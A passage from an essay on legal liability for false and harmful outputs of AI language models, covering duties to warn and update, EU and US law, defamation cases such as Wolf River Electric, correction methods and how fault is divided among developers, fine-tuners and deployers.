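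*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), decided by the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows how the conditions work. In July 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. The maker, Textron, had put a warning about riding on the back on the dashboard, where it would not warn someone already standing behind. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of a person killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently told nobody else in the company.

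The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would adopt § 10 and allowed Jenks's wife to present this evidence at trial. Textron objected that some racetrack employees already knew of the danger. The judge replied that § 10 concerns what a reasonable seller would assume about users, not what the victim actually knew.

The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is like the dashboard sticker. It does little for a patient who needs to know that the current version confuses milligrams with micrograms. If the deployer has learned of that fault, § 10 could require it to warn users. Ms Lind could not use § 10, because it covers only harm to people or property and her injury is to her reputation.

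### Why sellers seldom have to recall a product

The duty to recall in § 11 is much narrower. It applies only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller has chosen to start one. Even then, the seller is liable only if it fails to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. Bexis has collected scores of decisions that refuse to go further, about products ranging from toasters to forklifts. The courts mostly rely on these reasons:

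- Finding and replacing products already in use can cost an enormous amount, which customers will probably end up paying.
- If every safety improvement triggered a recall of older models, makers would face huge costs whenever they improved a product.
- Government agencies can gather better data than a jury on whether the public should lose a product.

New York's highest court gave another reason against a duty to recall in a 2010 case about a lift truck. The claimant argued that the maker should have recalled the truck for the same reasons that it should not have sold it. The court saw no justification for a separate duty that added nothing to the claim over the original sale. This objection is good while the claimant can still sue over the sale, but weaker if a repose period has ended that claim or the danger arose after the sale.

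Under the rule on voluntary recalls, a seller that recalls a product carelessly may be liable even though it might have escaped liability by doing nothing. This can look perverse, but the Restatement's reason, according to Smith, is that a seller should not get an easier standard by acting shortly before a regulator would have forced it to. He suggests that some software updates are in effect recalls, so a firm that releases one would have to do so with reasonable care.

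### Duties that grow with control

Smith, an American legal scholar, argues that a seller's duties should grow with its information about a product, its access to the users and its control over how the product works. He was writing about cars that send data to their makers and receive new software over the air. A seller that learns how its product performs in use can be obliged to deal with risks it did not foresee. If it can also reach the users, it may have to warn them. If it controls the product, it may have to update the product or restrict its use.

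His case on warnings is strong. The drafters of § 10 thought that constantly monitoring products in use was usually too burdensome and that warnings were always costly. They pictured a seller searching old sales records to find out who might still own the product. These burdens are smaller for a firm whose product reports its own faults and can display a message on its screen.

Smith acknowledges that the duty to update is harder to establish, because courts have repeatedly refused to recognise it. One of his two arguments for it is that subscriptions and software updates resemble new sales. If a firm updates the software of a home security system a year after selling the system, a court could judge the changes, and perhaps related changes the firm failed to make, by what the firm knew at the time of the update. A hazard left uncorrected would then be an ordinary design defect.

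His other argument relies on the seller's continuing control. All three leading cases that recognised a duty to update involved aircraft, whose makers continue to advise owners on maintenance and operation. In 1995 Michigan's highest court declined to impose the duty "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". Bexis correctly counts that decision as a refusal, but its wording leaves room for a duty where the seller has kept control.

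Hosted and open-weight models differ on almost every condition of § 10:

| Condition for a duty to warn | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The host has logs and complaints | The developer depends on its own tests and on reports from others |
| Identifying people at risk | Many users have accounts | Many users are unknown to the developer |
| Reaching them | A message can appear in the chat | A notice on the download page reaches only people who visit it |
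| Burden | Small | Small for a notice, very large for a search for every user |

Smith's argument fits a company that hosts a model better than it fits the car makers he wrote about. The host doesn't have to find or collect products it has already sold, so the main reason courts give for refusing to order recalls has little force here. The point about government agencies still applies to complete withdrawal, because a jury that shut down a chatbot would take it away from millions of people who had no complaint. A duty to repair one known fault is therefore easier to justify than a duty to withdraw the model.

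A host that can repair a fault should not be able to meet its legal duty just by warning users. If it knows that its model recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, telling users to be careful is a poor substitute for a filter. Warnings matter more for open-weight models, because the developer may be able to do little else. It can publish a corrected version and post a notice about the old one, but someone who downloaded the file a year ago may see neither.

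Under the argument that each renewal is a new sale, a monthly subscription to a hosted chatbot would also have a new release date every month, and a fault the firm knew about in May would count against what it supplied in June. A court would then not need to decide whether failing to repair the model is a separate wrong. The argument is less convincing for a model that a user downloaded once, for free, from a developer they have had no contact with since.

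Smith concedes that courts may prefer to leave new duties to legislatures, and that a duty to update could discourage makers from selling updatable products. He replies that the inability to update a product might itself be a design defect. By that reasoning, every open release of a language model could be suspect, because the developer can't update copies that others have downloaded. A court would need to weigh that loss of control against the benefits of open weights, such as letting a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to another company.

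### Updates under the European directive

European legislators adopted part of this reasoning in the product liability directive. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after it marketed the product, but not if the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. According to recital 50 (Council of the European Union, 2024), digital technology lets manufacturers keep control of products after marketing them. The recital gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video application that the owner must download from another company. If the application is defective, the television's maker is liable for the damage alongside the application's maker.

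Suppose a developer markets a hosted medical assistant in January 2027, and an update in June makes it confuse two drugs with similar names. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that the January version told them apart. It would probably also be liable if a regulator halved the safe dose of a drug in June and the assistant kept recommending the old dose, because the missing update would then be the defect. Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, and the developer could object on that ground. But the recital also mentions maintaining the product's safety, and a wrong dose is as much a safety problem as a security hole is.

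Recital 51 adds that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. A developer may leave a dangerous assistant unchanged but will have to compensate people who are injured. The directive therefore gives users no way to force a repair before someone gets hurt.

The same recital helps with the uncertainty over open weights, because it excuses a manufacturer when supplying or installing the update is beyond its control, such as when the owner does not install it. If Google markets a new Gemma in 2027 and never publishes a correction for a known danger, it could be liable for the missing update. If it publishes one and a user keeps the old copy, Google has done what it could. Recital 55 would also let a court reduce or refuse the user's compensation if the user was negligent in not installing the correction. This is a better result than treating Google as having either full control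 over downloaded copies or no control at all.

### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties to act, mainly for high-risk systems. These include AI for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

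Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread incident or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Until then, duties that depend on a system being high-risk do not apply to them.

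An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but the model behind it may fall under separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty. The duty also covers open-weight models in this class.

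Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One dangerous dose could qualify if it seriously injured the patient. A false accusation probably would not, unless the authorities treated it as a breach of data protection law. The report goes to a regulator and does not compensate the victim, but it could later help establish when the developer knew of the danger.

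### The right to have personal data corrected

Data protection law gives Ms Lind a more direct remedy if she lives in the European Union. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. She does not have to prove that the firm was at fault, that she lost money, or that anyone else read the answer. The firm must normally reply to a request within a month.

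In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR's accuracy requirement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was and received the answer that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

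By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the system, even if users no longer saw it. Whether that objection is right depends on whether the data is the answer or something in the weights. Treating the answer as the data is more sensible, because people can read it and check its accuracy. OpenAI could then comply by making sure that the accusation does not appear, whereas nobody can point to a record in the weights that says Holmen killed his children.

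In an earlier dispute in 2024, noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person, which would affect everything else ChatGPT said about them.

### Blocking, filtering and searching

The law can reasonably require only what engineers can achieve. Some corrections change the software around a model, while others change its weights.

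The bluntest correction is a name block, which stops the software from returning any answer that contains a certain name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write the names of several people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. It had falsely accused both men of wrongdoing. For Ms Lind, a block would stop about 10 false answers a month and 490 harmless ones. It would also block answers that name anyone else who shares her name. It would stop a paraphrased accusation that includes her name, but might miss one about "the owner of the accountancy firm".

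An output filter checks answers for the accusation itself. Suppose the false answers about Ms Lind use ten wordings equally often. A filter that blocks one exact wording stops one false answer a month and lets the other nine through. A better filter uses a second model to detect accusations of fraud against her in any wording. If that filter catches 95% of the false answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, a false answer will reach a user about once every two months, and five harmless answers will be blocked each month.

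Real complaints show how much the wording of an accusation can vary. Bot Mutiny reports that James Keene, whose suit against Google is still unproven, first complained of a May 2025 summary about a life sentence "for multiple convictions". In June 2026, nine months after his suit reached federal court, a summary allegedly placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. A filter for the quoted phrase could easily have missed the later summary, although both summaries accuse him of crimes that led to a life sentence.

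Grounding gives the model search results and instructs it to base its answer on them. Holmen's experience suggests that this can help a great deal when good sources exist. A model that follows the instruction strictly can provide little information about people who appear on few web pages, while one that doesn't may add an accusation that none of the pages contains, as happened to the Munich publishers. A deployer can reduce that risk by having a second program compare each accusation with the cited pages before the user sees the answer.

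### Editing the weights

Changing the weights would be a more complete correction if it worked reliably. Meng and colleagues introduced an influential editing method in 2022 that treats one layer of the model as a table linking subjects to facts about them. Engineers calculate a list of numbers *k* that represents the subject and another, *v*, that would produce the desired fact. They then slightly change the layer's weights *W* so that *W* multiplied by *k* gives *v*, while disturbing the results for other subjects as little as possible.

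Editing a single fact in a model works better for correcting a wrong capital city than for removing an invented crime. An engineer can replace "Lyon" with "Paris", but the model may contain no specific false fact about Ms Lind to replace. The accusation may come from general patterns in how the model writes about accountants and courts.

Later tests also showed that editing works less well than it had seemed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues edited models' answers to questions from widely used question-answering collections, then had the models answer freely, as they would for a user. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier work, which had fed the model the correct words of the expected answer as it went along and stopped it at the right length. Success fell drastically after 1,000 edits in a row. A host with thousands of complaints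 therefore cannot rely on these methods to deal with them one by one.

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without replacing it. Engineers typically train the model to give a lower probability to the unwanted text, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. Too little training against the unwanted text leaves the information in the model, but too much damages useful answers.

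In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes the information from a model. Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve useful abilities, the models still retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits, which allows only 16 different values, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding removed the change, just as 2.31 and 2.34 both become 2.3.

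The result matters most for open weights, because people often round a model's weights to run it on an ordinary computer. A developer could publish a corrected version in good faith, and a user could unknowingly undo the correction by rounding it. However, the experiment dealt with text the models had learned from, and there was never a document about Ms Lind's conviction for a model to unlearn.

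Retraining can change a model's behavior more generally. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test with thousands of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two models differ in other ways too, so training a model to admit uncertainty may not explain the whole drop in errors. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can greatly reduce false answers without losing many correct ones.

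Retraining takes longer than adding a filter and cannot guarantee that a particular sentence will never return. The experiments on editing and unlearning did not measure false accusations against private people, so they give no recurrence rate for a case like Ms Lind's. The host could best measure recurrence by asking its model about her in several hundred different wordings before and after each correction. If a court required a reasonable repair, a host that had run this test would be in a much stronger position than one that had only blocked the sentence in her letter.

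### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that Google failed to make a lasting correction to an AI summary about it. On 2 September 2024, its employees found the summary, which stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The complaint, attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), alleges that none of the four sources Google cited supported the claim. The attorney general's announcement named ten other parties and did not mention Wolf River.

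The false claim about Wolf River varied with the search terms. One summary said that the attorney general had sued the company in 2022 along with other solar firms. A search for a settlement returned a summary that listed it among several "solar lending companies" the state had sued, although Wolf River does not lend money. Google's autocomplete suggested "lawsuit" and "settlement" after the company's name, so people could reach these summaries without having heard of any dispute.

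PPC Land reports that the company documented $388,000 in contracts that customers terminated because of what they read, including one worth $150,000. These losses make the company's case stronger than Walters's, although the product duties described above do not cover them.

Wolf River sued in March 2025. Google said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had "acted quickly to fix it". According to PPC Land, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" on 11 November 2025 still returned a statement that Wolf River was facing a lawsuit from the attorney general over its sales practices. Google had known of the problem since March at the latest.

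Google may have corrected the summaries for searches containing "lawsuit" and missed the one containing "complaint", so the reappearance does not prove that Google did nothing. News reports about the case may also have made the problem harder by putting the company's name next to the false accusation on many new web pages that a search tool could draw from. In either case, the correction would have been too narrow. If each answer is a separate publication, the November one is also better evidence of fault than those from 2024, because by then Google had received a detailed complaint explaining why the accusation was false.

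No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court on 9 January 2026 because the company had missed the deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* explains that Google had 30 days to move the case after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. It had received a letter in March claiming $24.7 million in losses.

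## Dividing liability among developers, modifiers, deployers and users

Google trained the model that wrote the Wolf River summaries, ran it and displayed the results, so the solar company had an obvious defendant. Responsibility is harder to assign when different parties do these jobs.

In an invented case, a developer publishes a model's weights. A small software firm downloads them and fine-tunes the model by training it further on a local newspaper's archive. The newspaper runs the fine-tuned model on its own computers and offers it to readers as "Ask the Courier". A reader asks, "How did Dahl get away with cheating his customers?" Dahl owns a garage and has never been in trouble, but the chatbot replies that a court fined him for fraud in 2021.

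### How courts share out a loss

The rules for sharing a loss are easiest to see with a physical injury. Suppose another reader asks the same chatbot how to relight an old boiler, follows its dangerous advice and suffers burns that cost her $100,000. Several rules affect what she receives and who pays:

- Joint and several liability makes each liable defendant owe the whole compensation, so she can collect all of it from whichever one has money.
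- Proportionate liability makes each defendant owe only its own share, so she loses the share of any defendant that cannot pay.
- Comparative fault reduces her compensation by her own percentage of the blame. Under an older rule, contributory negligence, she gets nothing if she was at fault at all.
- Contribution lets a defendant that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. It does not change what she receives.
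- A contractual indemnity is one firm's promise to reimburse another for what it has to pay. It does not change whom she can sue, though it may leave a poor defendant better able to pay her.

Say a jury assigns 10% of the fault to her, 30% to the newspaper and 60% to the software firm, which is bankrupt.

| Rule | What she receives |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability with comparative fault | $90,000, all from the newspaper |
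| Proportionate liability with comparative fault | $30,000 |
| The same, but the court reallocates the bankrupt firm's share | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing |

A court reallocates the bankrupt firm's share by treating the firm as if it had never taken part, so her 10% and the newspaper's 30% become 25% and 75%. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a 1983 California decision that used this method and report that it is much more common in American law than splitting the missing share equally.

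If the newspaper pays $90,000, it can claim $60,000 in contribution, but only from a firm with no money. Joint and several liability therefore makes the solvent defendant, rather than the injured person, bear the risk that another defendant cannot pay.

### Who counts as a manufacturer in the European Union

The European Union's product liability directive makes liability joint and several, so the burned reader could claim her full compensation from any firm that is liable under it. Several firms probably would be. Under the directive, a manufacturer is a firm that develops a product, has someone else design it or puts its own name on it. The newspaper put its name on the chatbot, so it counts as a manufacturer even if its staff wrote no code.

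The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, and if the product's manufacturer controlled its integration. A component can be intangible, like a model inside a chatbot. The newspaper chose to build its chatbot on the fine-tuned model, so the software firm meets the integration condition. The original developer may meet it too, but the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software could protect it. The newspaper would still be liable for the component it chose.

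A component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or the instructions of that product's manufacturer. If the newspaper had asked for a model that no longer told readers to consult a professional, the software firm could blame the boiler advice on that request.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. This rule is hard to apply to open-weight models, because the directive treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open-weight licence usually lets anyone change the model. If that general permission counted as consent, the developer would legally control thousands of modifications it did not know about, and it could not defend itself by showing that one of them had caused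 the defect. A court would do better to require consent to the particular change. The software firm would gain little from arguing that the developer consented, because the firm produced the fine-tuned weights and is probably their manufacturer anyway.

The directive also does not let these firms reduce their liability to the reader because another party contributed to the harm, although her own fault can reduce it. The chatbot's terms of use cannot exclude her claim. Whichever firm pays her can then seek to recover the money from the others under national law, but the newspaper cannot recover it from a small software maker if their contract waives that right.

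Dahl cannot use any of this for the damage to his reputation, because the directive does not cover it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. These duties include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

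According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission uses the amount of computing as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

The software firm is far below the threshold. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens and the newspaper's archive contains 100 million, one pass through the archive takes about a hundred-thousandth of the original computing, because the computing needed to train the same weights grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. To become a provider, the firm would need an archive more than 33,000 times as large. Even then, it would only have to document its own changes and the new training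 data.

Below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible for compliance, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The provider could therefore be responsible for the paperwork of modified models it has never seen, though the law firm sees a possible exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since removing a model's safety tuning takes far less than a third of the original computing. This matters less for compensation, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. A court could therefore treat the software firm as a manufacturer under the directive even though it is not a provider under the Act.

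### Whether unlawful training taints later use

The newspaper may also worry about how the developer obtained its training data. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of EU data protection law, what follows if a developer processed personal data unlawfully to train a model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes three situations:

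- The model still contains personal data and the developer itself uses it. Authorities should decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. It may count against a developer that justifies the later use by its own "legitimate interests", which the law weighs against those of the people in the data.
- The model still contains personal data and another firm uses it. Authorities should consider whether that firm made an appropriate check before deploying the model.
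- The model is anonymous. Data protection law does not then apply to running the model as such, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

The newspaper is in the same position as the other firm, so it should ask where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found that the training broke the law. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risk to the people in the data. A newspaper that took the weights after a regulator had publicly condemned the training could hardly claim not to have known. However, the opinion does not make every deployer answerable for what the developer did. This division is sensible because a local newspaper can read a regulator's decision even though it cannot inspect trillions of tokens.

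The newspaper cannot avoid the check just because the developer calls the model anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

An authority that finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully can fine the developer, order it to delete data or, if proportionate, order it to erase the model. Erasing the developer's copy would leave the newspaper's copy in place, so the authority would have to act against the newspaper separately. The EDPB notes that a developer may have to notify deployers when it corrects or erases data, which is difficult if it does not know who downloaded the weights.

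The opinion gives Dahl little help. It concerns whether a firm had a legal basis for using personal data, and the model could have produced the false accusation even if the developer had trained it lawfully on accurate text. His right to have inaccurate data corrected is more useful, and he can exercise it against the newspaper, which produces the answers.

### The American AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so Dahl could sue under it.

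A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product, and strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. In most design cases, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill counts fine-tuning as part of a product's design, so the software firm would probably be a developer too.

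A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, even for personal use, so both the newspaper and the reader are deployers. Deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. A change is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it alters the system's purpose, function, design or use. If a developer invites people to fine-tune its weights, it has anticipated many of the changes they will make, so those changes would not count as substantial.

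If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that has done neither of these things. If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer takes its place and can then seek reimbursement. The newspaper could therefore leave the case even though it ran the chatbot without a filter. The rule makes more sense for a shop that installs a sealed product than for a newspaper that controls what its chatbot displays. Dahl could still try a defamation claim under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

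The clause on shared fault is confusing because it makes a developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each one caused. Joint and several liability normally means that each party owes the whole amount, while owing only a portion is proportionate liability. If the software firm were bankrupt, Dahl's compensation could depend on which kind of liability a judge applied.

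The bill also bars developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the ban also covers contracts with consumers. An open-weight licence that disclaims all liability might then be partly unenforceable.

The bill's treatment of reputation may conflict with the Constitution. Its findings say it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech", but a false accusation harms someone's reputation through its content. If a court treated a chatbot's answer as protected speech, a public figure would still have to prove actual malice, because Congress cannot remove that requirement by calling the answer a product.

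The bill is not law. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed no votes on it by the end of August. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A new version could have a better chance of passing, since Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

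*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents.

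Colorado has already passed a narrower law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, the law divides liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### Who could have prevented the accusation against Dahl

Suppose an expert asks the original model and the fine-tuned one the reader's question thousands of times. The original model produces an accusation that Dahl committed a crime in 1% of its answers, and the fine-tuned one does so in 6%, perhaps because the archive is full of court reports. A filter on the newspaper's site would have caught 90% of the accusations. Asking a neutral question, such as "Who is Dahl?", would have lowered the rate to 0.6%.

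Five in six of the false answers would not have appeared without the fine-tuning. The filter would have prevented nine in ten, and so would a neutral question. These shares add up to far more than 100% because more than one precaution could have stopped the same answer. A court therefore has to judge how carefully each party behaved, since it cannot divide responsibility by measuring causes alone.

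| Party | What it could have done | Defamation claim under current law | Claim under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tuned the model to avoid unsupported accusations | Probably none, because it sent nobody the accusation | Possible, if it was careless or the model was defective |
| Software firm | Tested the fine-tuned model on local names | Probably none, for the same reason | Possible, as a developer |
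| Newspaper | Installed a filter, or blocked questions about private people | The strongest claim, subject to any requirement of fault | Dismissed if a developer is in court and can pay |
| Reader | Asked a neutral question | None, unless he repeats the accusation to others | Only for intentional misuse |

The newspaper has the weakest excuse because it invited questions about local people, employed journalists who could have checked the answers in testing, and controlled what appeared on the screen. In the United States, it might argue that section 230 protects it because the model's supplier provided the words, but the newspaper's own computers generated the sentence, which neither supplier had written. The reader's question was loaded, but a newspaper should expect loaded questions about local people. Dahl's damages may still be lower if the reader already thought he was a cheat.

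The result would be different if the software firm ran the model and sent its answers to the newspaper's page. The firm would then be like a news agency that supplies an article to a newspaper, and Dahl could treat both the firm and the newspaper as publishers.

If only the newspaper is liable to Dahl, it will have trouble passing on the cost. A defendant can normally obtain contribution only from someone who is also liable to the injured person, and the software firm published nothing. The newspaper therefore needs a contractual indemnity from the firm. If the firm promised to cover losses up to $20,000 and Dahl wins $80,000, the newspaper bears the other $60,000. It has no comparable promise from the developer, since open-weight licences commonly disclaim liability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers can settle such matters by negotiation because both are usually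 corporations. That is plausible when a company buys access to a hosted model, but a small firm that downloads an open-weight model does not negotiate with the developer.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

In American negligence cases, a jury often sets the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when generative AI is involved, in an experiment with 199 Americans whom they recruited online. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, which gave 398 sets of answers. The victim lost $100,000 in each:

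- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her.
- A man gave a friend an AI diet plan and added his own advice to fast, which damaged the friend's kidneys.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced parts of it for other users.
- An AI system that was fixing a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring shop's data.

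Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Finally, they explained some liability rules and had participants repeat the task while a calculator showed how much money the victim could collect.

In the first round, 36% of participants with usable answers blamed the AI system in at least one accident. When they could no longer do so, the company often did not take over all of the AI's share. Three participants had each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then went different ways:

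| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Spread it in proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Under comparative fault, the last of these changes would reduce the victim's maximum recovery from $90,000 to $75,000. Among the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or user rather than to the company. That figure includes people who simply scaled up everyone's share. Only 27% gave the victim or user more than scaling up would explain, which is better evidence that participants were sparing the company.

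American law can prevent such shifts when the wrongdoer is an employee. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A court could treat an AI system's share the same way, but only if it accepted the comparison between software and an employee.

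The experiment also tested whether people change their percentages to help a victim collect. Some participants learned only about comparative fault and proportionate liability, under which a small change in the percentages makes a small difference to the money. Others learned about one of four rules with a sharp cut-off:

- joint and several liability for any defendant with at least 1% of the fault;
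- joint and several liability only from 51%;
- contributory negligence, which bars a victim who has any fault;
- a rule that bars a victim with 50% or more.

None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cut-off after participants learned about it, and one of those moved against the victim. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, justifying this with an assumption that the description did not support.

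Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. The results are consistent with this argument but do not establish it. For joint and several liability from 1%, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 7.5. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the answers started in the range where the researchers expected people to be tempted by the rule to change them. The proposal would also not help a victim who bears the AI's share of the blame.

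Real juries hear witnesses and lawyers, deliberate and decide about actual money. Their verdict forms do not normally list the AI system as a party to blame, so the change between the first two rounds has no direct counterpart in court. None of the accidents involved defamation, and most of the victims had made some mistake, whereas Dahl had made none. The experiment treated the developer and deployer as one company, so it does not show how jurors would divide fault among the firm that published the weights, the firm that fine-tuned them and the newspaper.

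## How the choice of rule affects the incentive to correct

How courts divide liability also affects firms that nobody has sued. A firm that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a financial reason to correct the model. That reason is weaker if victims or users bear much of the loss, or if most claims expire before anyone brings them.

### When a correction pays for itself

Consider a firm that cares only about money. It will correct a false answer if the correction costs less than the liability it avoids, which is the product of four numbers:

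*harm per false answer × false answers a month × months left in service × share of the harm that people successfully claim*

All the amounts that follow are invented. Each false answer about Ms Lind does $400 of harm on average, the model gives 10 of them a month, and the firm will keep it in service for another 24 months. The total harm is $96,000. A filter that stops every false answer costs $20,000, so it is well worth buying from society's point of view. The firm's own decision depends on how much of the harm she can claim:

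| Situation | Liability the filter avoids | Does the filter pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| She claims half of the harm | $48,000 | Yes |
| She claims a tenth | $9,600 | No |
| The time to sue ran from release and has ended | $0 | No |

The filter pays for itself only if she claims at least 21% of the harm. She may well claim less, because she can't claim for answers she never hears about, and a lawyer may cost more than she could win. In 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose name ChatGPT later refused to write, gave OpenAI 28 days to correct a claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually exposed the bribery. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (報新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, reports that he never sued.

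Legal fees strengthen the incentive. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Ms Lind sues for the full $96,000 and wins, and that defending the suit would cost the firm $150,000. The filter then saves the firm an average of $9,600 in damages and $15,000 in fees, which together are more than the filter costs.

A firm can also spread the cost over many complaints. Eugene Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that an AI company write its blocking software once and have it check a table of assertions known to be false. Each new complaint would need only a new entry. If the software costs $20,000 and each entry costs $200 to check and test, 100 complaints like Ms Lind's cost $40,000, or $400 each. At that price, correction saves the firm money even if people claim only a tenth of the harm. A large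 firm therefore has good reason to build such a system, but a local newspaper with one complaint may not.

### Why a firm may block too much

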